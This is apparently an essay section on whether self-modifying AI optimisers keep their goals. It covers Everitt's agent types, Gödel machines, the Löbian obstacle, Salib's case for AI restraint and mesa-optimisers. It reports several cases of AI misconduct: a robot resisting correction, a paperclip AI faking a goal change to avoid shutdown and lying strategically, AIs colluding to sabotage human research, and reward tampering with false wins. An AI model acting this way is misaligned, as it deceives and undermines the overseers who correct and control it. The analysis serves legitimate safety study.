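Their example is an AI that plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface. A bug lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always gives 1. Suppose normal play earns an average of 0.6 per step, as measured by the original function. After the change, the AI would have no reason to play well and would earn only 0.1 by the original function.

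| Agent | Predicted score if it keeps its goal | Predicted score if it replaces its goal | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Replaces it |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Either |
| Realistic | 6 | 1 | Keeps it |

Everitt and colleagues prove a result for each of three kinds of agent. A hedonistic agent can do no better than to give itself a utility function that always returns 1. An ignorant agent is indifferent to changing itself, so it may do so by accident, for instance by damaging its own circuits. If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts is also optimal by its original utility function in the situations it actually reaches.

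The proof for the realistic agent goes one step at a time. If the agent's present policy is optimal, it never adopts a new policy that would act worse, by the original utility function, after some possible observation. The agent gives every possible observation at least a small probability, so adopting such a policy would have a lower expected utility than keeping the present one. Any policy the agent does adopt must therefore also be optimal, and the same reasoning applies at the next step.

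In a later survey, Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, state three conditions for the result to hold:

1. The agent predicts future scenarios with a model, and evaluates them by its current utility function.
2. It can predict how changes to itself will affect its future policy.
3. Its utility function does not itself favour such changes.

Several common reinforcement learning methods, which train a system by rewarding it, produce agents that break these conditions. Model-free agents learn from experience how good each action tends to be, without predicting what will follow, so they don't meet condition 1. Q-learning breaks condition 2 because it values each action as though the agent will always act optimally afterwards. Condition 3 can fail when a system learns its utility function as it goes along.

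The argument from persistence assumes condition 1, since it concerns optimisers that score predicted results on their present goal. That makes the argument more secure, but it applies to fewer machines. For example, an AI could be excellent at chess but hedonistic, and would then give up chess as soon as it found the bug.

### A kept goal may still be the wrong one

The theorem applies to the utility function but not to the information that goes into it. A realistic chess AI would not change its goal, but if that goal is to receive a high reward signal, it might alter the chessboard program to report wins that never happened. Omohundro proposes defining the goal as winning real games instead of as a large number in the register that counts wins.

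Goal preservation also gives an AI a reason to resist correction. Suppose the depot's engineers try to correct the robot whose utility function counts parcels that leave the van instead of parcels delivered. A realistic robot would judge the correction by how many parcels will leave the van. If the correction made it spend more time finding addresses and less time unloading, the robot would have a reason to prevent it.

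Everitt and colleagues warn that something similar can happen when designers let a utility function change as the AI learns what people want. The AI judges the future by its current function, so it may modify itself to stop learning. But this does not rule out all learning about values. Miller and colleagues observe that an AI could want one thing if a mathematical conjecture is true and another if it is false, and would not need to change its goal when somebody settled the question. Designers could give an AI the fixed goal of doing what people want, and let it change its beliefs about what that is.

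### Why a more capable successor scores higher

The theorem's realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, so no change could improve its results. The theorem therefore does not show that an agent would make itself more powerful. Real machines are far from optimal, so a machine that compared successors in the same way would usually choose a more capable one.

Suppose the paperclip AI makes 100 clips a day. It could stop for ten days to build a successor that has the same goal and makes 120 a day. The AI would lose 1,000 clips while building, and the successor would need 50 days to make up the loss at 20 extra clips a day. If the factory closes in a month, the AI should keep making clips. If the factory will run for a year, building the successor leads to 6,100 more clips.

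Omohundro expects a machine with a long-term goal to have a strong incentive to improve itself, because a better algorithm improves everything the machine does from then on. A mistake about the goal would last just as long, so he expects such a machine to study itself carefully before changing anything. He doubts that forbidding it to alter its own code would do much to stop it improving itself, because it could build other agents to do the work.

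A more capable successor helps an optimiser only if it shares the optimiser's goal. An AI that maximises paperclips would therefore rather build a mediocre paperclip maker than a brilliant stamp collector. The stamp collector might use its greater ability to collect more stamps, and might also melt down the paperclip factory for materials.

Bostrom argues that better reasoning would help with almost any final goal, but he notes several limits. Intelligence takes time to acquire and uses storage and processing power. An agent with reliable expert advisers may not need much intelligence of its own. The larva of the sea squirt swims until it finds a suitable rock, then attaches itself permanently and digests part of its brain. An optimiser with a small task in a simple setting might likewise build a less capable successor if it needs fewer resources to run.

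However, even a modest goal can give an agent some use for more power. Bostrom imagines an expected-utility maximiser that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep checking that there are 32, because each check slightly raises the probability that it has succeeded. He makes this point about resources, but it applies equally to building a more accurate successor to do the checking. This reason is very weak, and any real drawback for the agent could outweigh it. By contrast, Bostrom expects an agent to place a very high value on improving itself if its goal is nearly unlimited and it has a chance to become the first superintelligence.

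### When changing the goal serves the goal

Sometimes an AI would achieve its present goal better if its successor had a different one. Omohundro describes three such cases, which all arise because a utility function has to exist in some physical form.

- The goal may refer to itself. If an agent's utility is the length of time for which its stored utility function has the value zero, it should rewrite that function. Omohundro thinks nobody is likely to want such a system, but Bostrom gives a more natural example, an agent whose goal is to become the sort of agent that compassion motivates.
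- Storing the function may use a lot of memory. An agent could then delete the parts that it never expects to need.
- Other agents may respond to what the function contains. An agent that visibly values revenge, even when revenge is expensive, may deter attackers. Omohundro credits this case to Carl Shulman.

The response of others is the most important of these, and Miller and colleagues explore it through a story about a paperclip AI. When the AI reaches roughly human intelligence, its programmers become frightened and consider turning it off. It could promise to look after them, but they would realise it would have no reason to keep the promise once it was safe. So it changes its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to the programmers' wishes, because it expects to make more paperclips this way than if they turned it off. Later it gives weight to the rest of humanity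 too, so that other people will not fear it, and by the time it could turn everybody into paperclips, it no longer wants to.

Miller and colleagues argue that an AI can produce more paperclips by changing its goal than by keeping its old goal and acting as if it had the new one. The change itself can help because other agents react to the AI's goal as well as to its actions.

Suppose the paperclip AI can make 100 clips with its own wire, or 200 if Alice sends it more in exchange for a promise to pay her later. Paying her would use up resources worth 30 clips. Once the wire arrived, the AI would keep all 200 clips by not paying and end up with 170 by paying, so it would not pay. Alice foresees this and sends nothing, which leaves the AI with 100. Now suppose the AI builds a successor that also loses the equivalent of 50 clips in utility if it breaks a promise. The successor would value cheating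 at 150 and paying at 170, so it would pay, and Alice can safely send the wire. The successor ends up with 170 clips, whereas one with the original utility function would end up with 100, so the new utility function serves the original goal better.

The change helps only if Alice can tell it has happened. Miller and colleagues therefore expect an AI to change its goal mainly when it expects the change to serve its old goal better, it cares how others will treat it, and others can at least partly observe its utility function. If it could fool everyone, it would do better to fake the change. A trained model's utility function is hard to determine, so Alice might have little evidence to judge by, although Miller and colleagues expect an AI's actions to reveal some of what it values.

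An AI might not bind itself to complete honesty. Miller and colleagues imagine one defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker who knows the castle is strong will leave, one who knows it is weak will destroy it, and one who is unsure will raid the surrounding fields. If everybody knows the AI cannot lie, even its silence reveals that the castle is weak, so it loses the castle half the time. But if everybody knows it can lie, the attacker learns nothing and always raids the fields. Suppose the AI loses 10 units in a raid and 100 if the castle is destroyed. Its average loss is then 50 if it cannot lie and only 10 if it can.

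Bargaining can favour other changes to an agent's goal. If two agents have to agree on how to split $100, and one has changed its goal so that it would visibly hate to receive less than $80, the other will probably accept $20. But if both have made this change, they cannot agree and both get nothing.

Goals do not persist in these cases, but the AI still compares successors by its present goal, and the successors are still optimisers. An AI could make some promises credible more simply by building a successor with a fixed rule to pay its debts, but that successor would be slightly less of an optimiser than one that weighed up each payment.

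### How a series of bargains can reverse a goal

Each change may be an improvement by the AI's goal at the time, but the series may still end badly by its original goal. Miller and colleagues describe a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser that form an alliance. To make it binding, both adopt a utility function that weights clips and tacks equally. Then they meet a powerful AI that loves tacks and hates clips, and threatens war unless they adopt its goal.

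Suppose a war would leave the world with 100 clips and 100 tacks, while surrender would leave it with no clips and 300 tacks. Under the shared utility function, war scores 100 and surrender scores 150, so both allies surrender. The original paperclip maximiser would have chosen war, which leaves 100 clips, but its successor chooses the outcome with none.

The paperclip maximiser could have prevented this by adding a clause to the first agreement that made its successor reject any later change that was worse by the *original* goal. But allies may not trust a partner whose new goal comes with such a clause, and an AI that needs the alliance badly enough might have to leave the clause out.

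Miller and colleagues think fierce competition could erode almost all of an AI's original goal. They suppose that many AIs with the same technology compete for resources they need to survive, and that any AI slightly less competitive than its neighbours dies. They also suppose that the AIs cannot agree to compete less. Each AI gives a fraction *p* of the weight in its utility function to influencing other AIs, for example by being a trustworthy ally, and the rest to its other goals. If a higher *p* brings more resources, the survivors will have *p* close to 1. The survivors might even end up with nearly the same utility function, although Miller and colleagues stress that this is only a possibility.

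Under such competition, the paperclip AI's successors would be optimisers, but they would care very little about paperclips. An AI far more powerful than any other agent would have much less reason to change its goal, and Miller and colleagues expect it to keep the original one.

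## Can an optimiser make sure that its successor keeps the goal?

The argument from persistence assumes that an AI that wants a successor that shares its goal can build one, but wanting this is not evidence that it can. Gandhi refuses the pill that would make him want to kill people because he knows what it does. If somebody had mislabelled the bottle, he could take the pill despite his love of peace.

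Small risks also add up over many redesigns. If each redesign keeps the goal with probability 0.95, and a lost goal never comes back, the goal survives 20 redesigns with probability 0.95^20, or about 0.36. At 0.99 per redesign, the probability is about 0.82 after 20 redesigns and 0.37 after 100. Yudkowsky and colleagues imagined an AI that makes a million changes to its code. To have a 90% chance of keeping its goal throughout, that AI would need a failure rate of no more than about one in ten million per change.

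These figures assume that redesigns fail independently and at a constant rate, and both assumptions may be wrong. The 0.05 may be the chance that the AI's whole method of copying goals is flawed. If the method is sound, it would keep working, so the goal would survive all 20 redesigns with probability 0.95. More capable successors may also make fewer mistakes. If the failure rate starts at 0.05 and halves with every redesign, the goal survives any number of redesigns with probability 0.90. A long series is therefore safe only if AIs become more reliable at passing on goals as they become more capable.

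### A machine that proves each rewrite is better

An AI could try to eliminate the risk by requiring a proof before every change. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile.

The machine starts with two subroutines. One works on the machine's task, perhaps rather badly, and the other searches for proofs. The search begins from axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's own initial code, the environment and the utility function, which counts computing time as a cost. The searcher produces candidate rewrites and attempted proofs until it proves a statement of this form:

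utility of switching to the new code now > utility of continuing with the present code

The machine then runs the new code, which may replace everything, including the proof searcher.

The right-hand side of the inequality includes any better rewrites that the present code would find later. Suppose a rewrite would bring 110 units of utility, and the present code would bring 100 if it never changed. If the searcher would otherwise find a rewrite worth 150, but the delay would lose 5 units, then continuing to search is worth 145. A machine with correct axioms cannot prove that switching now is better, so it keeps searching. Schmidhuber calls the rewrites that pass this test globally optimal, because running one is better than waiting for any alternative the searcher might produce. There may still be better programs that the searcher would never find.

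The test protects the goal because the machine judges every rewrite by its present utility function, as Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent does. The machine could delete that function, but only after proving that doing so would bring about more of what the function measures.

However, the machine has to pass over some real improvements because, as Kurt Gödel showed, any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Schmidhuber grants that in certain environments the machine could never prove any rewrite useful, and that limited time and memory prevent it from finding other proofs. He answers that humans cannot do much with an unprovable improvement either. This is doubtful, since engineers often adopt improvements that they have tested but never proved. The guarantee also depends on the axioms about the environment. If those axioms leave out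 ice, the machine can choose the frozen hill on the basis of a valid proof.

### Why can't the machine trust its own future proofs?

Schmidhuber's example of a rewrite that might be easy to justify is doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher. But a faster search helps mainly by finding useful rewrites sooner. To count that as a benefit, the machine has to show that the rewrites it will later prove useful really will be useful.

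Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). A tiling agent approves building agents like itself, so that the design can repeat indefinitely, like a pattern of floor tiles. In the simplest version, an agent takes an action only if it can prove that the action achieves its goal.

Suppose the delivery robot works this way and wants to hand its round to a faster successor that follows the same rule and uses the same axioms. The robot cannot check the successor's decisions in advance, because the successor will find routes that the robot cannot foresee. So the robot needs a general assurance that any route the successor can prove safe is safe.

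The mathematician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that a formal system that includes arithmetic can prove "if this system proves P, then P" only when it can already prove P. So if the robot could prove its assurance for every route, it could prove that every route is safe, including one over a collapsed bridge.

The proof relies on a sentence that refers to itself. Suppose the robot's system has proved the assurance for the bridge, and let L be the sentence "If the system proves L, then the bridge is safe."

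1. Suppose the system proves L. It can then also prove that it proves L.
2. From L and the fact that it proves L, the system can prove that the bridge is safe.
3. By the assurance, the bridge is safe.
4. So if the system proves L, the bridge is safe. This is exactly what L states, so the system has now proved L.
5. Since the system really does prove L, step 2 applies, and the system proves that the bridge is safe.

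The argument did not depend on any fact about the bridge. An agent that relies on proof therefore cannot give blanket approval to a successor with the same proof system, unless that system is so defective that it would approve anything. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this the Löbian obstacle.

Agents that reason about knowledge or belief instead of proof can run into it too. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once they include self-referring sentences like L. It offers two replacement logics that avoid the inconsistency and still reasonably model how people know and believe things.

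### Partial solutions

The simplest way round the obstacle is to give each successor a weaker proof system. If the robot's axioms state that a weaker system is reliable, the robot can trust a successor that uses that system. That successor will need a still weaker system for its own successor. A robot that starts with 20 such layers can approve a line of 20 redesigns, and the last machine in the line can approve none. This may be enough for a project of known length, but it is odd for self-improvement, because each generation is supposed to be more capable yet can trust less mathematics. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also found technical constructions that let the line continue indefinitely, though they considered the underlying problem only partly solved.

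Another solution restricts what the successor may do. Nik Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that approving a successor means affirming every judgement it might ever make, which is much harder than accepting a single judgement. Weaver can handle the problem if the successor may only think and the first agent does all the acting, but it becomes much harder if the successor may act. The first agent could also ask the successor for its proofs, because checking a proof takes far less ability than finding one. But it would then have to check every decision, and would hold its successor back just as Gwern's human supervisor holds back a trading system.

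Self-reference causes trouble for probabilities as well as for proofs of certainty, so an expected-utility maximiser might not escape the obstacle by building a successor that would very probably do well. Consider the sentence "The robot gives this sentence a probability below 0.5." If the robot gives it 0.5 or more, the sentence is false, and if it gives less, the sentence is true. A robot that knew its own probabilities exactly would notice this and have to keep changing its answer. Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky and colleagues showed in 2013 that the contradiction disappears if the robot knows its probabilities only to within some margin, which can be as small as we like. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues later described a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical claims under which a reasoner comes to trust its own later estimates.

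These results are about beliefs, but a self-modifying agent also needs a rule for deciding which changes to accept. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff gave only a crude extension of their work to expected utility and left open what that rule should be for an agent that reasons with probabilities.

Builders of actual self-improving programs have mostly avoided the question. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) finds that these programs use statistical tests where Schmidhuber's machine would use proofs. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for instance, is named after his design and can rewrite its own code, but it uses external benchmarks to evaluate the results.

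Tests can limit the risk, but it takes a very large number of them to show that a failure rate is very low. After 300 independent trials without a failure, we can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. To be equally confident that it is below one in ten million, we would need about 30 million trials without a failure. The trials would also have to resemble the situations the successor will later face, and a successor with a different goal might have no opportunity to pursue it until the testing is over.

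### How a small error of choice can grow

Everitt and colleagues proved that a realistic agent keeps its goal if it always chooses perfectly. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, asked what happens if it is slightly imperfect. They use the same model, with the same discount factor γ, and consider four imperfections:

- The agent sometimes makes a choice that is worse than the best one by up to ε.
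- Its utility function differs slightly from the one that people want it to have.
- Its beliefs about the environment are slightly wrong.
- It discounts the future at the wrong rate.

To measure the damage at step *t*, they calculate how much of the utility still attainable from that step onward the agent will fail to obtain. For the agent with imperfect choices, the worst case is

loss = ε / γ^(*t* − 1), up to a maximum of 1/(1 − γ)

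With γ = 0.9 that maximum is 10. The table gives the worst-case losses for an error of 0.01. (The formulas are exact only up to a constant factor.)

| Imperfection | Step 1 | Step 21 | Step 41 | Step 67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly worse choices | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.68 | 10 |
| Slightly wrong utility function | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Slightly wrong beliefs | 1.65 | 1.65 | 1.65 | 1.65 |

Imperfect choice is the least harmful of these errors at first, but it can eventually destroy all value because the agent discounts future losses. If the discount factor γ is 0.9, a modification that has no effect for 66 steps and then makes the agent useless forever causes a loss of 10 units at step 67. Seen from step 1, that loss is 10 × 0.9^66, which is less than 0.01, so an agent that tolerates errors of 0.01 might accept the modification. An agent that could not modify itself would still have the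 same tolerance at step 67, and would refuse to behave so badly because the loss would no longer be far away. More patient agents deteriorate more slowly. With γ = 0.99, the worst-case loss at step 67 is about 0.02 out of a possible 100.

An agent that chooses perfectly but has imperfect knowledge does not deteriorate in this way. It never adopts a change that looks worse by its own beliefs and utility function, so its later versions act on the same slightly wrong information as the first, and self-modification adds no further harm. The loss does not grow even if the agent's discount rate is also wrong. But if an agent with any of these errors also chooses imperfectly, the loss can again grow exponentially.

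This is less reassuring about limited knowledge than it sounds, because in the model the agent always gets exactly the new policy it selects. "Wrong beliefs" therefore includes mistakes about the world but excludes misjudging what a redesign will do, which is the mistake Gandhi would make with a mislabelled bottle. For real AIs, misjudging a redesign may be the more likely error.

The result about imperfect choice may be too pessimistic. Tětek and colleagues calculate worst cases, in which every error does the most harm it can, and do not claim that a typical agent would do so badly. They also assume that nobody corrects the agent along the way. They argue that a designer who wants a guarantee has to consider the worst case, and they suspect that more realistic models of error would give similar results over long periods.

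### Would an AI refuse to improve itself?

If passing on a goal is this difficult, a sensible AI might decide not to try. Salib, who first circulated his argument in May 2023, thinks that most AIs able to improve themselves would have good reason not to do so. People fear that a more capable AI will have different goals from theirs and win any conflict. An AI has the same reason to fear a more capable successor.

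Salib argues that an AI that copies its goal into its successor can create a rival. If the paperclip AI's utility function counts only the clips that it makes itself, a successor with an exact copy of the function will count only the clips that the successor makes, and will have a reason to take the first AI's wire. He expects such goals to be common, because training usually rewards a system for its own results and not for anyone else's.

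A goal that covers all clips, whoever makes them, would prevent the rivalry. But the AI may not have the goal that its designers wrote down. In goal misgeneralisation, a system learns to pursue something that was merely correlated with reward during training. Salib describes an AI that researchers rewarded for opening chests in a virtual world where keys were scarce. When they moved it to a world with twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless.

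In the same way, an AI rewarded for making paperclips might come to value bending metal into the right shape. If it trained a successor with the same rewards, the successor might discover that casting is faster and come to value casting. The successor would make more clips, but the first AI would still regard it as a disaster. The first AI could easily copy the reward function, but its learned goal is spread across billions of parameters, which it would have to understand before it could build that goal into a newly trained system. Zhang and colleagues find no evidence that current language models have such complete access to their own workings.

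An AI will hold back from improving itself only if it recognises the danger before it acts. Salib argues that AIs will probably become able to recognise the risk first, then to improve themselves, and only later to align a successor, which means giving it the right goals. A system that can deliberately improve itself must already know that it has goals and that another system could have different ones. There also seem to be many more ways to build a capable successor than to build one that also has the right goals. So he predicts that AIs of roughly human ability would pause until they had solved alignment, and that progress would level off there, "at least if AIs have their way".

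That condition may well fail. Companies can go on building better models, with AI doing part of the work, whatever the AI prefers. Salib suggests that a few highly capable AIs might agree among themselves to stop this, and might sabotage human research by corrupting data or adding bugs. They could show one another their code so that each could trust the others to keep the agreement. As he notes, that works only if they can understand the code, and AIs that could read each other's goals that well would already have solved much of the problem that makes successors dangerous.

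Another objection is that many improvements don't change the goal. The AI could run the same program on faster processors, or buy more accurate maps. Salib accepts that better hardware is a fairly low-risk improvement, but he thinks it might require something as conspicuous as building a chip factory. He also argues that a large enough increase in speed could change an AI's priorities, just as a human mind running at enormous speed would have trouble dealing with objects that now seemed to move very slowly. This is plausible for enormous gains in speed, but an AI could rent more computers and run only twice as fast. A faster paperclip AI might also choose different methods and still have the goal of making paperclips.

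Simple goals may also be easier to pass on. An AI with a short, explicit utility function, such as a formula that counts clips in a stock database, could copy the formula exactly and might even prove that a new search method still uses it. An AI that cared about human wellbeing in all its variety would have more to check. If so, Salib's argument would give more reason to expect restraint from the AIs people have least reason to fear than from the ones they should worry about. However, a goal that is simple to state need not be simple inside a trained network, where "paperclip" is a learned concept and a successor may draw its boundaries differently. This objection to Salib is therefore strongest for choice machines whose goals are written separately from the rest of the program.

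### How good do the odds have to be?

An AI may build a successor even if it recognises that the successor might not keep its goal. Suppose the paperclip AI can achieve 100 units of utility alone. A successor would achieve 1,000 units if it kept the goal and none if it did not. If *p* is the chance that it keeps the goal, building the successor has an expected utility of 1,000*p*, which is more than 100 whenever *p* is above 0.1. The AI should therefore build the successor even if it is 85% sure that the successor will lose the goal.

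In general, *p* has to be greater than

(utility alone − utility after failure) / (utility after success − utility after failure)

so the answer depends heavily on the stakes:

| Situation | Alone | Success | Failure | Chance needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large improvement | 100 | 1,000 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Small improvement | 100 | 110 | 0 | 0.91 |
| Failed successor also destroys existing clips | 100 | 1,000 | −500 | 0.40 |
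| People will soon switch the AI off anyway | 20 | 1,000 | 0 | 0.02 |

Salib's argument is strong when the gain is small or a failed successor would do active harm, but weak when the gain is large, and weaker still when the AI has little to lose. Human developers, as he points out, are likely to replace an older model once they have a better one, so many AIs may be in the last row of the table.

The AI may also be able to wait. Suppose success is worth 1,000 units and a successor built now has a 0.5 chance of keeping the goal, for an expected value of 500. Spending a year learning to check successors would raise the chance to 0.9 but reduce the value of success by 5%, to 950. Waiting is then worth 855, so the AI should pause, although building now would be better than never building. This supports the temporary pause that Salib predicts. Waiting would be less attractive if a rival might build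 its own successor first.

A series of good bets can still lose the goal. Suppose each successor can build another machine that has a 0.5 chance of keeping the goal. The gain is tenfold if the new machine keeps it, and everything is lost if it does not. Each successor should accept the bet, because it multiplies expected utility by five. After 20 rounds, the chance that the original goal has survived is about one in a million. The betting should stop once the next machine offers less than a twofold gain, but the goal may have been lost many rounds earlier. The last machine could still be a very capable optimiser, because losing the original goal does not make a successor worse at pursuing a different one.

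## What would turn a system that is not yet an optimiser into one?

The first optimiser in any line of optimisers was not built by another optimiser. A table of rules has no goal to pass on, so goal preservation gives it no reason to build an optimiser. Optimisers will become common only if other systems turn into optimisers more often than optimisers turn into something else.

### Entering and leaving

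Suppose a large number of AI systems go through a series of redesigns, some by people and some by the systems themselves. Each redesign turns a non-optimiser into an optimiser with probability *a*, and turns an optimiser into a non-optimiser with probability *b*. If the present share of optimisers is *s*, the share after the next redesign is

*s* × (1 − *b*) + (1 − *s*) × *a*

The share stops changing when as many systems enter the group as leave it, so that *s* × *b* = (1 − *s*) × *a*. Solving for *s* gives

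long-run share of optimisers = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

The last column of the table gives the share after 20 redesigns if there were no optimisers at the start.

| *a* | *b* | Long-run share | Share after 20 redesigns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.83 | 0.59 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 1 | 0.02 |

Suppose that at each redesign a non-optimiser has a probability *a* of 0.001 of becoming an optimiser, and an optimiser has a probability *b* of 0.01 of ceasing to be one. Optimisers then level off at about a tenth of all systems, because so few other systems become optimisers, even though each optimiser has a 99% chance of remaining one at each redesign. If *b* is zero, optimisers never stop being optimisers and every system eventually becomes one, but starting from none, 20 redesigns bring their share only to about 2%.

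Nobody has measured *a* or *b* for AI, and neither is likely to be constant. A planner with a crude scoring function is much closer to being an optimiser than a thermostat is, so *a* will depend on both the starting design and who redesigns the system.

### The ball and the satellite

In 2020 the AI safety researcher Alex Flint defined an optimising system as one that tends to move towards a small set of target states from anywhere in a much larger basin of attraction, and keeps doing so when something disturbs it. A ball in a valley qualifies because it rolls to the bottom from any point on the slopes. So does a building site with its builders, who will rebuild a wall if somebody knocks it down. A satellite does not qualify, because if something pushes it into a new orbit, it stays there.

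Flint's term is much broader than "optimiser", since it covers the ball, which doesn't predict or score anything. But we can apply his definition to AI development as a whole, treating the engineers, the companies and the machines as one system whose state is the mixture of designs in use. Calling optimisers a stable attractor then means claiming that this system moves towards optimisers from many starting points and returns to them after a disturbance. The satellite, by contrast, stays in its orbit, but nothing draws other satellites into that orbit.

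A system can also have more than one attractor. Flint also describes a program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess. If someone overwrites the guess halfway through with another positive number, the program still arrives at about 1.414, but a negative number leads it to −1.414, which its formula treats as an equally good answer. AI development might likewise have several stable end points, with the starting design determining which one it reaches.

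One critic of Flint's definition pointed out that we can make a basin look as large as we like by adding irrelevant variables that the system always resets to zero. Omohundro's claim that self-improving systems converge from almost any starting design has the same weakness. A programmer could produce a million versions of one rule table by renaming its rules, and whether the claim holds for "almost any" design would depend on whether we count them as one design or a million. It makes more sense to weight each design by how likely people are to build it.

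### nostalgebraist's challenge

In 2022 the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist challenged people who expected advanced AI to pursue a fixed final goal. Nostalgebraist granted that an AI that already has such a goal will want to protect it, but argued that this does not explain why anything would come to be organised around a fixed goal in the first place.

According to one reply, Yudkowsky thinks that goals start out unstable and that some process, such as training or self-modification, makes them more stable, because stable optimisation is more powerful. nostalgebraist doubted this last step, partly from experience of building machine-learning systems. Engineers use gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks by many small corrections, every day, but they never rely on it alone for a whole project. A training run may fail, or produce excellent scores and useless output,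 so people inspect the result, change the data or the target, and try again. Similarly, good managers want their staff to take small steps and talk with them often, rather than work out a formula for the project's goal and pursue it ruthlessly.

In all these cases, optimisation is useful because something outside the optimisation process can stop and redirect it. This creates a problem for the usual argument about AI risk, because if a powerful optimiser with a slightly wrong goal does terrible things, then an AI that isn't yet an optimiser has the same reason as Salib's cautious AIs not to build one.

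One commenter asked in response whether such an AI would build an optimiser if it had all the guarantees it wanted and unlimited time to get the goal right. If so, caution only delays the change. In the model, *a* would then start low and rise as the AI learns to check its work.

Another commenter tried to remove the problem by counting the whole process by which an agent's preferences change as part of its utility function. A nine-year-old boy who avoids girls will probably feel differently at fourteen, but his utility function would already include that change. Every agent's goals would then be stable by definition, so saying that they are stable would predict nothing, for much the same reason that Shah's all-purpose utility function predicts nothing.

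The useful answers to nostalgebraist are specific accounts of how a system might become an optimiser. There are at least four.

### Conflicts between a system's own aims

In his 2008 talk, Omohundro considers a machine that is meant to play both chess and draughts. Suppose each game has its own program, which takes over the processor whenever it can, and the constant switching wastes a fifth of the machine's time. In a ten-hour day, the machine plays each game for four hours. If it switched only once a day, it could play each for nearly five. Giving the machine a number for how much a game of chess is worth compared with a game of draughts would end the conflict. The machine could also use that number to decide what to do when the processor is available for only an hour.

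A machine with several aims could plausibly acquire a single scale this way, and the process resembles the contracts between subagents that Wentworth and Lorell described. But a timetable, which is just a rule, would also end the waste. The scale is better only if circumstances change often enough to make the timetable a poor fit.

The machine must also have aims before they can conflict. Two rules in a rule table may undo each other's work, but nothing in the table represents this as a loss. Under Omohundro's mechanism, *a* is therefore high for systems that already pursue goals clumsily and close to zero for systems that don't pursue goals.

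### Parts that gain influence

The reply to nostalgebraist illustrated how stable goals could develop with the example of Alice, a woman who turns into a werewolf at every full moon. Human Alice and werewolf Alice want different things, so each spends effort undoing the other's work. Both would like to have a stable goal, though they disagree about which one. As human Alice becomes more capable, she may chain up the werewolf or find a cure. The two may instead agree to become a single agent with a compromise goal.

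Both Alices are already optimisers while they are in control, so the example explains how an unstable optimiser becomes a stable one. We can look for the same change among simpler parts in a real program, Eurisko. *Implementing a Safe “Seed” Self* (Waser, 2014) quotes the computer scientist Douglas Lenat's account of this early-1980s program, which invented its own rules of thumb and rated their value. One rule quickly reached 999, nearly the maximum. Lenat's team eventually worked out that it was adding its own name to the list of discoverers of each valuable conjecture. Another rule was to delete all machine-made rules because they were terrible. Eurisko happened to delete that rule among the first, which ended the problem.

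Eurisko's rules closely fit part of the reply, since rules that secured their own influence lasted while those that undermined themselves vanished. But the successful rule predicted no outcomes and pursued no goal, and its high rating was no guide to its value. Selection among a system's parts favours whichever parts gain influence, and these will be optimisers only if influence depends on achieving results. Lenat's team eventually protected a small piece of code from changes by the rest of the program, which is the kind of outside check that nostalgebraist had in mind.

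### Training that produces a planner

Evan Hubinger and four co-authors argued in 2019 that training can produce an optimiser even if nobody designs one. They called the result a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that itself searches for actions that score well on some internal goal. Evolution is the familiar precedent, since it produced humans, who can plan, through a process that involved no planning.

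Their simplest model asks where training should spend its effort. Suppose training can apply a total amount of optimisation *P* to a system that will face *N* kinds of task. It can tune separate habits for every kind, or it can spend an amount *x* on a search procedure that then adds *f*(*x*) to performance on all of them. The optimisation that goes into each kind of task is

(*P* − *x*) / *N* + *f*(*x*)

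Let *P* be 1,000, and suppose that spending 200 on search adds 5 for each kind of task. With ten kinds of task, habits alone give 100 for each, while the mixture gives 80 + 5 = 85. With 1,000 kinds, habits alone give only 1, while the mixture gives 0.8 + 5 = 5.8. Search becomes worthwhile above 40 kinds of task.

So training is more likely to produce planners when the tasks are varied, which is also when designers benefit most from planners. But the model assumes that training can find the search procedure. This may fail, because gradient descent makes small corrections and a half-formed search procedure may be useless. A penalty for slow answers would favour habits over planning. Attaching a separate search program to the network would do the same, because it would make search inside the network less necessary.

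Training is also an answer to nostalgebraist's point about caution. A careful builder worries about what an optimiser would do in every situation, whereas gradient descent corrects only what happens during training. An optimiser that behaves well in training is much easier to produce than one that behaves well everywhere. So although no sensible engineer would deliberately build an optimiser with the wrong goal, training might produce one, much as it produced the chest-opening AI that hoarded keys.

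### Competition between lineages

In the model so far, every system leaves one successor. If companies copy successful designs and drop the others, systems that achieve more will leave more successors. When *a* was 0.001 and *b* was 0.01, optimisers had a long-run share of 0.09. That share rises to 0.89 if an optimiser leaves 1.1 successors for every one that another system leaves, and falls to about 0.01 if it leaves only 0.9.

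A ten per cent difference in success therefore matters far more here than the rate of entry, provided at least a few systems enter. It is less obvious which side has the advantage. Yudkowsky described a possible future in which a company has people working on a safer version of its AI, but the version that modifies itself freely is much more powerful, and two foreign governments have already stolen the code. In that situation the least restrained design spreads. But nostalgebraist's examples suggest that in an ordinary market, a product that pursues its target to absurd extremes will lose customers to one that checks with its users.

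Competition also favours systems that copy themselves well, whether or not they optimise. A computer worm can spread to millions of machines without predicting or scoring anything. Planning is worth the computation only in some kinds of work, so competition might leave a mixed population, with optimisers dominant in areas such as research and rare in routine jobs.

### Would a satisficer stay a satisficer?

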